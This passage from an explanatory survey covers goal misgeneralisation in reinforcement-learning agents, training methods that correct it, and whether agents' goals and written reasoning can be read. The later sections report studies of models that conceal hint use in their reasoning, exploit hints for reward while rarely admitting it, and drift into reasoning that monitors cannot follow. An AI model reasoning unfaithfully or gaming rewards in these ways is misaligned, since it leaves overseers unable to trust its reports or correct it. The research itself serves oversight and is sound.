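Goal misgeneralisation differs from specification gaming, in which the agent scores highly on a reward function that is wrong. As Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that misgeneralises its goal scores badly in the new situation even though the reward function is right. The robot in the empty corner, for example, would get no reward if its behaviour were still being scored.

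An incompetent agent also scores badly, but its behaviour isn't directed at any goal. If the robot's wheels slip on a new floor and it spins on the spot, its abilities have failed, whatever its goal is. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. If the window ledge is too high for the robot's arm, leaving the parcel there isn't evidence of a wrong goal.

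Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction into a test. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes through a new environment: that the agent is pursuing some reward function, or that it is following an arbitrary rule with no goal behind it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau),$$

meaning that the goal-directed explanation makes the path more likely. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability above 99.9% that a policy heading reliably for the wrong square was goal-directed. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck elsewhere, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where researchers have to judge from behaviour.

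A learned goal also differs from a sub-goal that an agent selects. The agent built by Bagaria and colleagues has a separate test for each sub-goal, and a researcher can list and inspect these tests. A learned goal may have no such record. It describes where the agent's behaviour leads, and the definition used by Shah and colleagues does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

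### CoinRun and the cheese maze

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When they placed it at random, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as well as before.

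The training levels varied a great deal in layout, but the agent needed variety in the coin's position, which never changed. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it.

The researchers also examined the agent's value function. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the estimated value was highest just before the wall, but the agent carried on through the wall all 114 times it got there. The value function had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right, so someone who inspected only the value function would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

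In a second experiment, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The habit persisted when the cheese was placed anywhere in a small region around the corner during training, and faded only when that region was fairly large.

Sometimes it is unclear which goal is the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. If the designers wanted lines, this is goal misgeneralisation, but nobody could tell from the training reward alone whether colour or shape mattered.

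A fourth agent had to collect keys to open chests, and was rewarded only for opening the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the numbers, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It occasionally tried to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. The robot that loops to collect a bonus for picking up its key behaves similarly, but this agent had never been rewarded for picking up a key.

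Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions that make such failures possible. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere, and some proxy must correlate with the reward during training but not afterwards. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions. They expect agents to prefer proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback, as collecting keys does compared with opening chests.

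### When the agent's own success changes the situation

In these experiments, people created the unfamiliar situation by moving the coin or the cheese, but an agent can also create one itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world where it gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points, but each one protected the agent from the next monster. Training attempts lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step attempts had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it switched to apples.

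In another experiment, the agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping better always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never recovered. The rule for earning reward never changed, but the agent had become good enough at chopping to reach a state that its earlier experience did not cover.

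The same paper includes an example that nobody designed to show the problem. Other researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, alongside an expert bot that visited them correctly. The agent learned to follow the bot. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, losing points at each wrong sphere. It did far worse than a policy that moves at random, even though its input included its past rewards, which gave it the information it needed to detect the mistake.

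This is why competence can make the failure more serious. An agent that gets stuck scores about zero, while one that efficiently pursues a wrong goal can score well below zero. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. If the second model is biased, improving the first lets the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently. With a better map of the building, for example, the parcel robot would still go to the empty corner, but it would get there sooner.

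It can be difficult to tell whether a real failure is goal misgeneralisation or the result of a wrong reward. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, gave detailed advice on shoplifting, although its training was meant to make it harmless as well as helpful. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model had been trained mostly on innocent questions, for which an informative answer was always right. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. If so, the reward was wrong and this was not goal misgeneralisation. Settling the question would require knowing what the reward was in cases that training rarely covered.

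Most of these examples are also weak evidence about how common the problem is, because researchers designed them to produce it, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. But they do show that an agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

If several goals fit the training equally well, something else must determine which one the agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent received 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. Many agents then trained in a second stage with a different goal object, and some trained with a distracting object in the maze that did not affect the reward.

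This produced 298 agents. Brown and Young put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, to find out what it had learned to pursue. There were 24 objects, including one colour and two shapes that had never served as goals. Each agent made 100 attempts with each of the 276 possible pairs.

The agents might have behaved erratically, since training had never required them to choose between two goals. To check, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo formula from chess:

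$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

The formula requires preferences to be consistent with one another. If an agent chooses A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, it should choose A over C nine times in ten. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they correctly predicted the preferred object 89.7% of the time. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never encountered in training.

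Those preferences depended on the whole training history. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had brought it any reward in the second stage. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

#### How the predictions work

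The 89.7% figure comes from predicting some of an agent's choices from the others. Brown and Young also wanted to predict choices from the training history alone, before testing the agent. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million adjustable settings with ten hidden numbers, which determine how much the agent values each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and the agent tends to choose the object with the higher value.

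Training on a goal object raises the values of its features until the object as a whole reaches a target value. Features that the agent picks up easily get more of the increase. Ignoring interactions between features, the value of feature i rises by

$$\Delta v_i = \frac{k_i}{\sum_{j \in g} k_j}\,\bigl(V_{\text{target}} - V_g\bigr),$$

where g is the goal object, V_g is its value before training, and k measures how easily the agent picks up a feature. In the fitted model, k is about 9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, and the target is about 1.4. With all values starting at zero, two training histories give these results:

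| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

In the second case, the first stage has already raised red to 0.79, so a red cross is more than halfway to the target before the agent has trained on one. This leaves a smaller increase for red and the cross to share. Diamonds stay at 0.61 because nothing in the second stage lowers their value. Brown and Young observed all three effects in the real agents: shared features became stronger, new features gained less, and old ones persisted. The method resembles a 1972 theory of animal conditioning, in which an animal learns little about a new signal if a familiar one already predicts the food.

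With its constants fitted to all the agents, the method identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3%. On a stricter measure that excluded attempts where the agent reached neither object, the figures were 79.0% and 71.7%. The method also still predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals when its constants were fitted only to agents trained on one, and it did so better than the alternatives.

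A version that treated the two stages as simultaneous reached 87.1%, almost as good as the full method. So whether the first stage happened matters a great deal, much more than whether it came before the second.

These results come from one type of neural network, one kind of maze and a single training run for each history. The preference for shape over colour is a known tendency of such networks and may not carry over to other types. The method has been tried on at most two stages. An agent that sets its own practice goals may go through thousands in an order nobody planned, and predicting its final goal from its history would require a record of them all.

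### Why a good average can hide the wrong goal

In CoinRun, training on a few levels with the coin away from its usual place made a large difference. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when a few such levels are not enough and what training method could compensate.

A mouse trained to find cheese in a maze (the true goal) may instead learn to go to the corner (a proxy goal). A maze with the cheese in the corner does not separate the two goals, because the best route to the corner is also the best route to the cheese. Putting the cheese elsewhere usually separates them. A maze separates the goals by C if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the true goal.

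Let α be the share of separating mazes in training and β their share after release. The concern is that α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Write V(π; Λ) for the average true return of a policy π over a collection of mazes Λ, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Standard training is meant to maximise this average over the training mazes. In practice it stops short of the maximum, and ε is the largest shortfall the trainer accepts.

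The first theorem says that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is perfect for the proxy goal after release and satisfies both

$$V(\pi; \Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

and

$$V(\pi; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C.$$

If mazes that distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one are rare enough in training, a policy with the wrong goal can perform well enough there and still do badly later.

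Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 training maze in 1,000, and the trainer stops once the mouse's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets the best possible return in the other 999 mazes and loses at most 1, the maximum return, in the remaining one. Its average is therefore at most 0.001 below the best, a tenth of the shortfall the trainer accepts. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes after release, and going to the corner loses 0.8 in each of them, the same mouse's average falls 0.72 below the best.

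The theorem shows only that training may accept the wrong goal. Whether it does depends on which goal the agent learns more easily, which Brown and Young investigate. A trainer could also demand a smaller shortfall. If the shortfall had to be under 0.001, a mouse that lost the full point in the separating maze would fail. But the trainer usually does not know the best possible average, and the last thousandth may take a lot of training.

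### Training for the worst case

The remedy is to judge the policy by its worst mazes instead of its average. Its regret in a maze θ is the gap between the best available return and the return it gets:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta).$$

An adversary, another part of the training program, chooses mazes to make the agent's regret as large as possible, and the agent learns to make it small. The approach is called minimax regret because it aims for a policy whose largest regret is as low as possible.

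According to the second theorem, if π comes within ε of that aim, then for any mixture of mazes from the same space,

$$V(\pi; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon.$$

The proof relies on the agent seeing the whole maze, which means some policy is optimal in every maze and has a largest regret of zero. A policy whose largest regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every maze, including those it meets after release. This bound no longer depends on the share of separating mazes in training.

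In the example, only 1 maze in 1,000 separates the corner from the cheese, but the adversary can show that maze to the corner-seeking mouse repeatedly. If the mouse loses 0.8 there, its largest regret is at least 0.8, which is 80 times the accepted shortfall of 0.01, so the trainer cannot stop until the mouse goes for the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see everything. A robot that has to guess which of two closed cupboards holds the parcel will sometimes guess wrong, so no policy has zero regret in every case. The agent then has no incentive to reduce its regret in easy situations below the level that is unavoidable in the hardest ones.

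An adversary that simply looked for low returns would not work, because some mazes have no solution. With a discount rate of 0.999, three mazes might look like this to a mouse that always goes to the corner:

| Maze | Best return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 20 steps away | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, 20 steps away | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cheese walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

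Only the second maze can teach the mouse anything about its goal. An adversary that selects mazes for low returns has no incentive to choose the second over the third. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary, about 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable under most training mixtures, and the agents failed even in ordinary mazes.

### How an adversary finds the rare mazes

The adversary needs no information about the proxy goal, or even about whether one exists. Prioritised level replay, the simpler of the two methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, keeps a store of 4,096 mazes. In some rounds, the adversary draws 256 new mazes at random, runs the agent in them, estimates the regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret. In other rounds, the agent trains on mazes from the store, and the adversary updates its regret estimates.

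If 1 maze in 1,000 separates the goals, one turns up in about every fourth batch. With random sampling, the mouse would practise on it briefly and move on. With regret-based selection, the maze stays in the store for repeated practice because the corner-seeking mouse does badly on it and the estimated regret is high. Once the mouse has learned to go for the cheese, the regret falls and other mazes replace that one.

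The second method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored mazes by adding or removing walls or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese relative to the corner, so they could turn one separating maze into many but could not create the first one.

Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return. The practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that maze. If the mouse once found the cheese by chance for a return of 0.98 but averages 0.1, the estimated regret is the difference, 0.88. For comparison, the researchers also used an exact version, which solves each maze with a separate algorithm, but few real tasks have such a solver.

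### Results and failures

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with random sampling on three tasks. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the mouse may learn to look for the dish. In the third, a version of the keys and chests task, most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests.

Agents trained on randomly sampled mazes learned the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks until about 10% of the mazes separated the two goals. In the dish task, 1% was enough. Langosco's group had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, so the threshold varies by task. Longer training helped a little. In the dish task, with 1 separating maze in 1,000, agents gradually corrected themselves when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With even fewer such mazes, random sampling still did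 worse than most of the regret-based methods after 1.5 billion steps.

The regret-based methods usually trained on mazes that separated the goals far more often than they would have by chance. In the corner task, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of mazes separated the goals, and some did so with a smaller share. ACCEL with the exact regret calculation did well on all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. The extra search roughly doubled the running time.

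The size of the advantage depends partly on how the researchers set up the tasks. In the dish task, they represented the dish six times in the agent's input and the cheese only once, to make the dish easier to learn. When they represented both objects only once, random sampling was fairly reliable too.

The simpler adversary seldom found separating mazes when they were extremely rare, and it had nothing to store when there were none. ACCEL could overcome this even when the original training mixture contained no separating mazes, but only if the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese freely.

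In the key task, ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it had to estimate regret from past results. The agent rarely achieved a high return in mazes with many keys and few chests, so those results didn't show the adversary that a high return was possible. Suppose the best possible return is 2.8, but the agent averages 0.9 and its highest return so far is 1. The estimated regret is then 0.1, although the true regret is 1.9. Because the estimate is so low, the adversary drops the maze that would have corrected the agent and fills its store with less useful ones.

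Some trained agents also had blind spots. The researchers tested one agent from each method in 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. The better methods produced agents that succeeded at more positions, but some agents still failed at scattered ones. The theorem guarantees good results everywhere only if training finds a nearly ideal policy, which present methods do not always do.

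### Choosing tasks as well as mazes

An adversary can choose what the agent has to do as well as where. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) presents ATLAS, which applies both regret-based methods to pairs of tasks and mazes. A task might be to go to a ball and then to a red square. ATLAS stores each task as a reward machine, a diagram of stages with rules for moving from one to the next, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when it completes the last stage.

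Random pairs of tasks and mazes are mostly useless for training, since a task may require opening a red door in a maze without doors. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing. ATLAS kept pairs that were difficult but solvable, and some versions altered the task and the maze together. Its agents did far better, both on randomly generated problems and on 150 problems the researchers designed by hand.

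Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested whether agents could do the tasks, not whether they had learned a proxy goal. ATLAS takes over much of an expert's work in choosing training situations and tasks. People still supplied the conditions used to define the tasks, such as being in front of an object or carrying it, and the rules for judging from the agent's view whether each one holds. An error in one of those rules would affect every task that uses that condition.

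### When the reward is wrong in the rare cases

The adversary can search only among situations that people have made it possible to generate. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings with friends, which were always in restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking restaurants, although she wants video calls. Including a pandemic in training could have prevented this, but somebody would have had to think of it. If the intended and unintended goals lead to the same behavior in every available situation, a different safeguard may be necessary, such as having the agent ask a person when it meets something unfamiliar.

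Abdel Sadek and colleagues also state their assumption that when the adversary finds a situation that separates the true goal from the unintended one, the reward there must favour the true goal. In their mazes this is easy to ensure, because a computer can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

A wrong reward would make the method work against its purpose. Suppose the parcel robot is rewarded for coming within half a metre of the parcel, and in 1 room in 1,000 the parcel lies just behind a thin wall. A robot that goes through the door needs 20 steps, for a return of 0.135 at a discount rate of 0.9. A robot that drives up to the wall gets the reward after 5 steps, for a return of 0.656. Under the written reward, the robot that fetches the parcel has a regret of 0.52.

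With random sampling, this mistake would lower the well-behaved robot's average return by about 0.0005, too little to affect training much. An adversary that looks for regret would store the room and present it repeatedly until the robot learned to stop at the wall. The second theorem would still hold, but only for the reward as written. Automating the choice of training situations can therefore correct a wrong goal only where the reward is right, and it makes reward errors in rare situations more harmful. Somebody has to check the reward in rooms that random sampling would rarely produce.

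## Whether people can understand what an agent found without them

To check an agent's goal, people first have to find out what it is. With the parcel robot, a researcher can move the parcel and see whether the robot still drives to the far corner. But an agent that finds its own goals may find thousands, and nobody can test each one this way. Reading the goals would be quicker, if the agent stores them in a form people can read.

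### A vector, a test and a sentence

Suppose the parcel robot has discovered for itself that it should get the key. Its program might store this sub-goal as a vector, a list of numbers such as (0.8, −1.3, 0.2). It might instead store a test of whether the key is in the gripper, or a sentence such as "First I need the key."

Vectors are common in systems built from neural networks. In a 2017 design by Vezhnevets and colleagues, a "manager" network sends a "worker" network sub-goals as vectors, and nobody assigns the numbers a meaning. An overseer can search for situations that match a vector, or alter the vector and see whether the robot behaves differently, but must still guess the meaning from examples. If every matching situation shows the robot holding the key beside the shelf, the vector could stand for the key or for the shelf.

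Demin and Ponomaryov, in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery*, built an agent whose sub-goals are tests on named sensors. On a 25-by-25 grid, the agent must collect items of types 1, 2 and 3, in that order. It can sense that it has picked up an item, but not which type. Its first rule for the last item is to turn towards a type 3 item and move onto it, which fails whenever the agent has not yet collected a type 2 item. The program tries adding conditions to such rules and keeps a condition as a sub-goal if it raises the success rate by more than 0.2. If the agent already had a type 2 item in 30 of 100 attempts, the rule works 30% of the time without the condition "has type 2" and every time with it, so the program keeps the condition.

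Demin and Ponomaryov could read the finished policies and confirm that they were the best possible in each experiment. An overseer can see exactly which situations pass each test the agent builds and which larger goal the test serves. But the experiments covered only small grid worlds, where people had chosen the sensors and the agent could not lose an item it had collected. When an agent builds its tests from camera images, someone has to work out what each test matches.

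An agent's plan is easiest to read when it is written in sentences. An overseer can judge whether the plan makes sense and whether it would break a rule. But the text alone doesn't show whether the plan drives the agent, because a plan with no effect on behaviour would look just as convincing. One way to check is to change the text and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. When researchers deleted a trick from the notes of one of the Eko agents, the agent built fewer towers, so that note did affect its behaviour.

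### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, and its ideas exist only as numbers inside a network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to people. They knew AlphaZero's final goal was to win and were looking for the intermediate goals in its plans.

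Before each move, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and others it rated lower, and recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, after each move. They then looked for a vector **v**, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

$$\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \quad \text{for every move } t.$$

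Here **z**⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred continuation and **z**⁻ for those along a worse one. A vector that satisfies the inequality represents something the preferred continuation has more of. Reversing the inequality finds things the preferred continuation avoids. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

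Most of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. First, they checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They chose a version that seldom picked the same move as the final one in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. Then they checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining vector more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived both filters.

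Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the continuations and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, but unevenly. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

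In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White a few moves later. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. A person can follow this once they have seen the moves. It is harder to say what the puzzle has in common with others for the same concept. Schut and colleagues' method produces no written description of the concept, and they concede that the common element may not be clear.

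The researchers present the study as a proof of concept because four players are too few for firm conclusions. They also acknowledge that the lesson may have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They could have tested this with a second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, a comparison they made when teaching other programs but not with the grandmasters. Because they had selected concepts that were easy to teach, the results do not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

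Finding a concept in a network does not prove that the concept drives the program's moves. Schut and colleagues write that such causal links are difficult to establish, and they list this as one limitation of explaining programs through concepts.

Some of what AlphaZero learned was already familiar to people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) accurately predicted many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although nothing in training had rewarded human-like play. Concepts were harder to detect in the deeper layers of another network, which played at grandmaster level. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. Guessing would be right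 half the time if a concept were equally likely to be present or absent. The two programs differ in design and training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of human examples.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A language model can write out its reasoning in words, which ought to make its plans easier to read than a chess program's. Companies often teach models to do this with worked solutions from people. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped this step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text. DeepSeek then rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places, but neither rewarded nor penalised the content of the reasoning.

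For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. The training method compared the reward of each response, rᵢ, with those of the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format, and 4 have the correct answer. Each correct response then has an advantage, A, of about 1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. Training makes the whole of a correct response more likely, including any unexplained abbreviation or switch into Chinese.

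On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the human competitors' average. The responses also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had rewarded the model for checking its work.

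The reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Other models also mix languages. According to *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), they do so mainly in their reasoning, and more on harder tasks, but usually answer in the language of the question. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces the mixing to the reward. During a small model's training, its mixed-language responses to English mathematics problems received higher rewards on average than its single-language ones, which reinforced the mixing.

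For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style. It then added a reward for consistent language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}.$$

The reward is the share of words in the target language, so a piece of reasoning with 180 English words out of 200 gets 0.9 if the target is English. DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The model's language gradually became less consistent without the reward but stayed consistent with it. Adding the reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. The full DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, slightly more than R1-Zero. Because R1 had also received other training, this comparison does not measure the effect of readability, but it shows that a more readable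 style did not prevent a high score.

The language reward is itself a proxy for readability. A page of English nonsense would earn the full reward, while reasoning that switches languages would earn less, even though a bilingual reader might understand it.

### Does readable reasoning cost performance?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that the cost is unavoidable. They measure a model's "language drift" by how far its probabilities for reasoning and answers differ from those of people responding to the same prompts:

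$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. It is large when the model, π, rarely produces things that people often write.

There is a proof that if training rewards only the final answer, the language a model reasons in can drift without limit. The chance of a correct answer is the same whether the model reaches it through plain English or a private code, so the reward does not favor either. Training on examples written by people limits this drift, because a model that drifts too far from people's language matches the examples less well. These results support the view that human demonstrations help keep an agent understandable.

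A third theorem, the basis for the claim about lost reward, is that loosening any limit on drift allows a higher reward. But this can be true even if the reasoning stays exactly the same, because measured drift also rises when a model becomes more accurate than people. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes the same reasoning as they do but is right 99% of the time. Its drift is about 0.14. At 99.99% accuracy the drift is about 0.60, and it grows without limit as the accuracy approaches 100%.

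Sullivan and Koller recognise that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems most people get wrong, a model that wrote people's usual reasoning and then gave the right answer would have to be using the words in a different sense. But the model could instead write a correct solution in plain English, which would be unusual but readable. Their measure captures how unusual a text is, not how hard it is to understand, so the theorem does not show that readable reasoning must lower performance.

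Sullivan and Koller's experiments are better evidence of a practical problem. When the original model could not already do a task, reinforcement learning changed its language more than training on examples did. Models trained in separate runs, from the same original model and on the same data, also came to write differently. Sullivan and Koller suggest that even a model trained on the same tasks might therefore be unable to monitor another. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose in which leading models wrote passages that looked meaningless but performed considerably worse when these were removed, so an overseer can't assume that such passages are noise.

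Other measurements show a smaller or less consistent loss of readability. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training only for correct answers lowered readability by 2.1 points, as scored by another language model. The paper's method, REMUL, also trains for faithful reasoning and kept an average score of 94.1.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weaker models could use the reasoning of stronger ones. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, gave two small models progressively longer parts of each, and recorded how often these could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to be less helpful, but the correlation was only −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate at 81%, came 11th for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1,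 both at 70% and still among the four most accurate, came first and third. A highly capable model can therefore produce reasoning that is usable, at least by another model. The more helpful reasoning was often long and repetitive, which may not suit a human reader.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

A model's written reasoning can be easy to read and still leave out what determined the answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what influenced the model. They often test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model uses it.

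*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, for example, and another said it came from a stolen answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and an AI judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and had little to do with model size. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key more often (79.4%) than the professor (53.9%). The rate was lowest (35.5%) for a hint that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

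These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, but only 39% of the time in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Judging Young's cases a second way gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. The tests all show that models often leave out an influence on their answer, but they do not establish a single rate.

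Which text the overseer sees also matters. By a rougher keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning mentioned the hint 93% of the time, and its final answer never did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines a similar set of 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of them, only the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8% neither the reasoning nor the final answer did. Outsiders often cannot read the full reasoning of commercial models. Roytburg and colleagues left out models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because the companies provide only summaries.

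The goal a model writes down can differ most clearly from the one driving its behaviour when training rewards a shortcut. Young describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward. The models mentioned doing this in fewer than 2% of cases. To a reader, their reasoning would usually have looked like an attempt to solve the problem, although they had learned to follow the hint.

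The model may also settle on the hint before it writes anything. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, simple programs that predict something from a network's activations, to predict whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning were as accurate as an AI monitor that read the full reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the monitor. A network's activations, which people can't read directly, may therefore be more informative than its sentences. But a probe has to be trained on examples of what it should detect, so somebody must already suspect the particular influence or goal.

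As Young notes, Baker and colleagues argue that written reasoning may help people spot dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't fully match the computation behind it. An overseer who reads that a model intends to cheat has a reason to investigate, but learns much less when the model writes nothing of the kind.

### How much the missing expert explains

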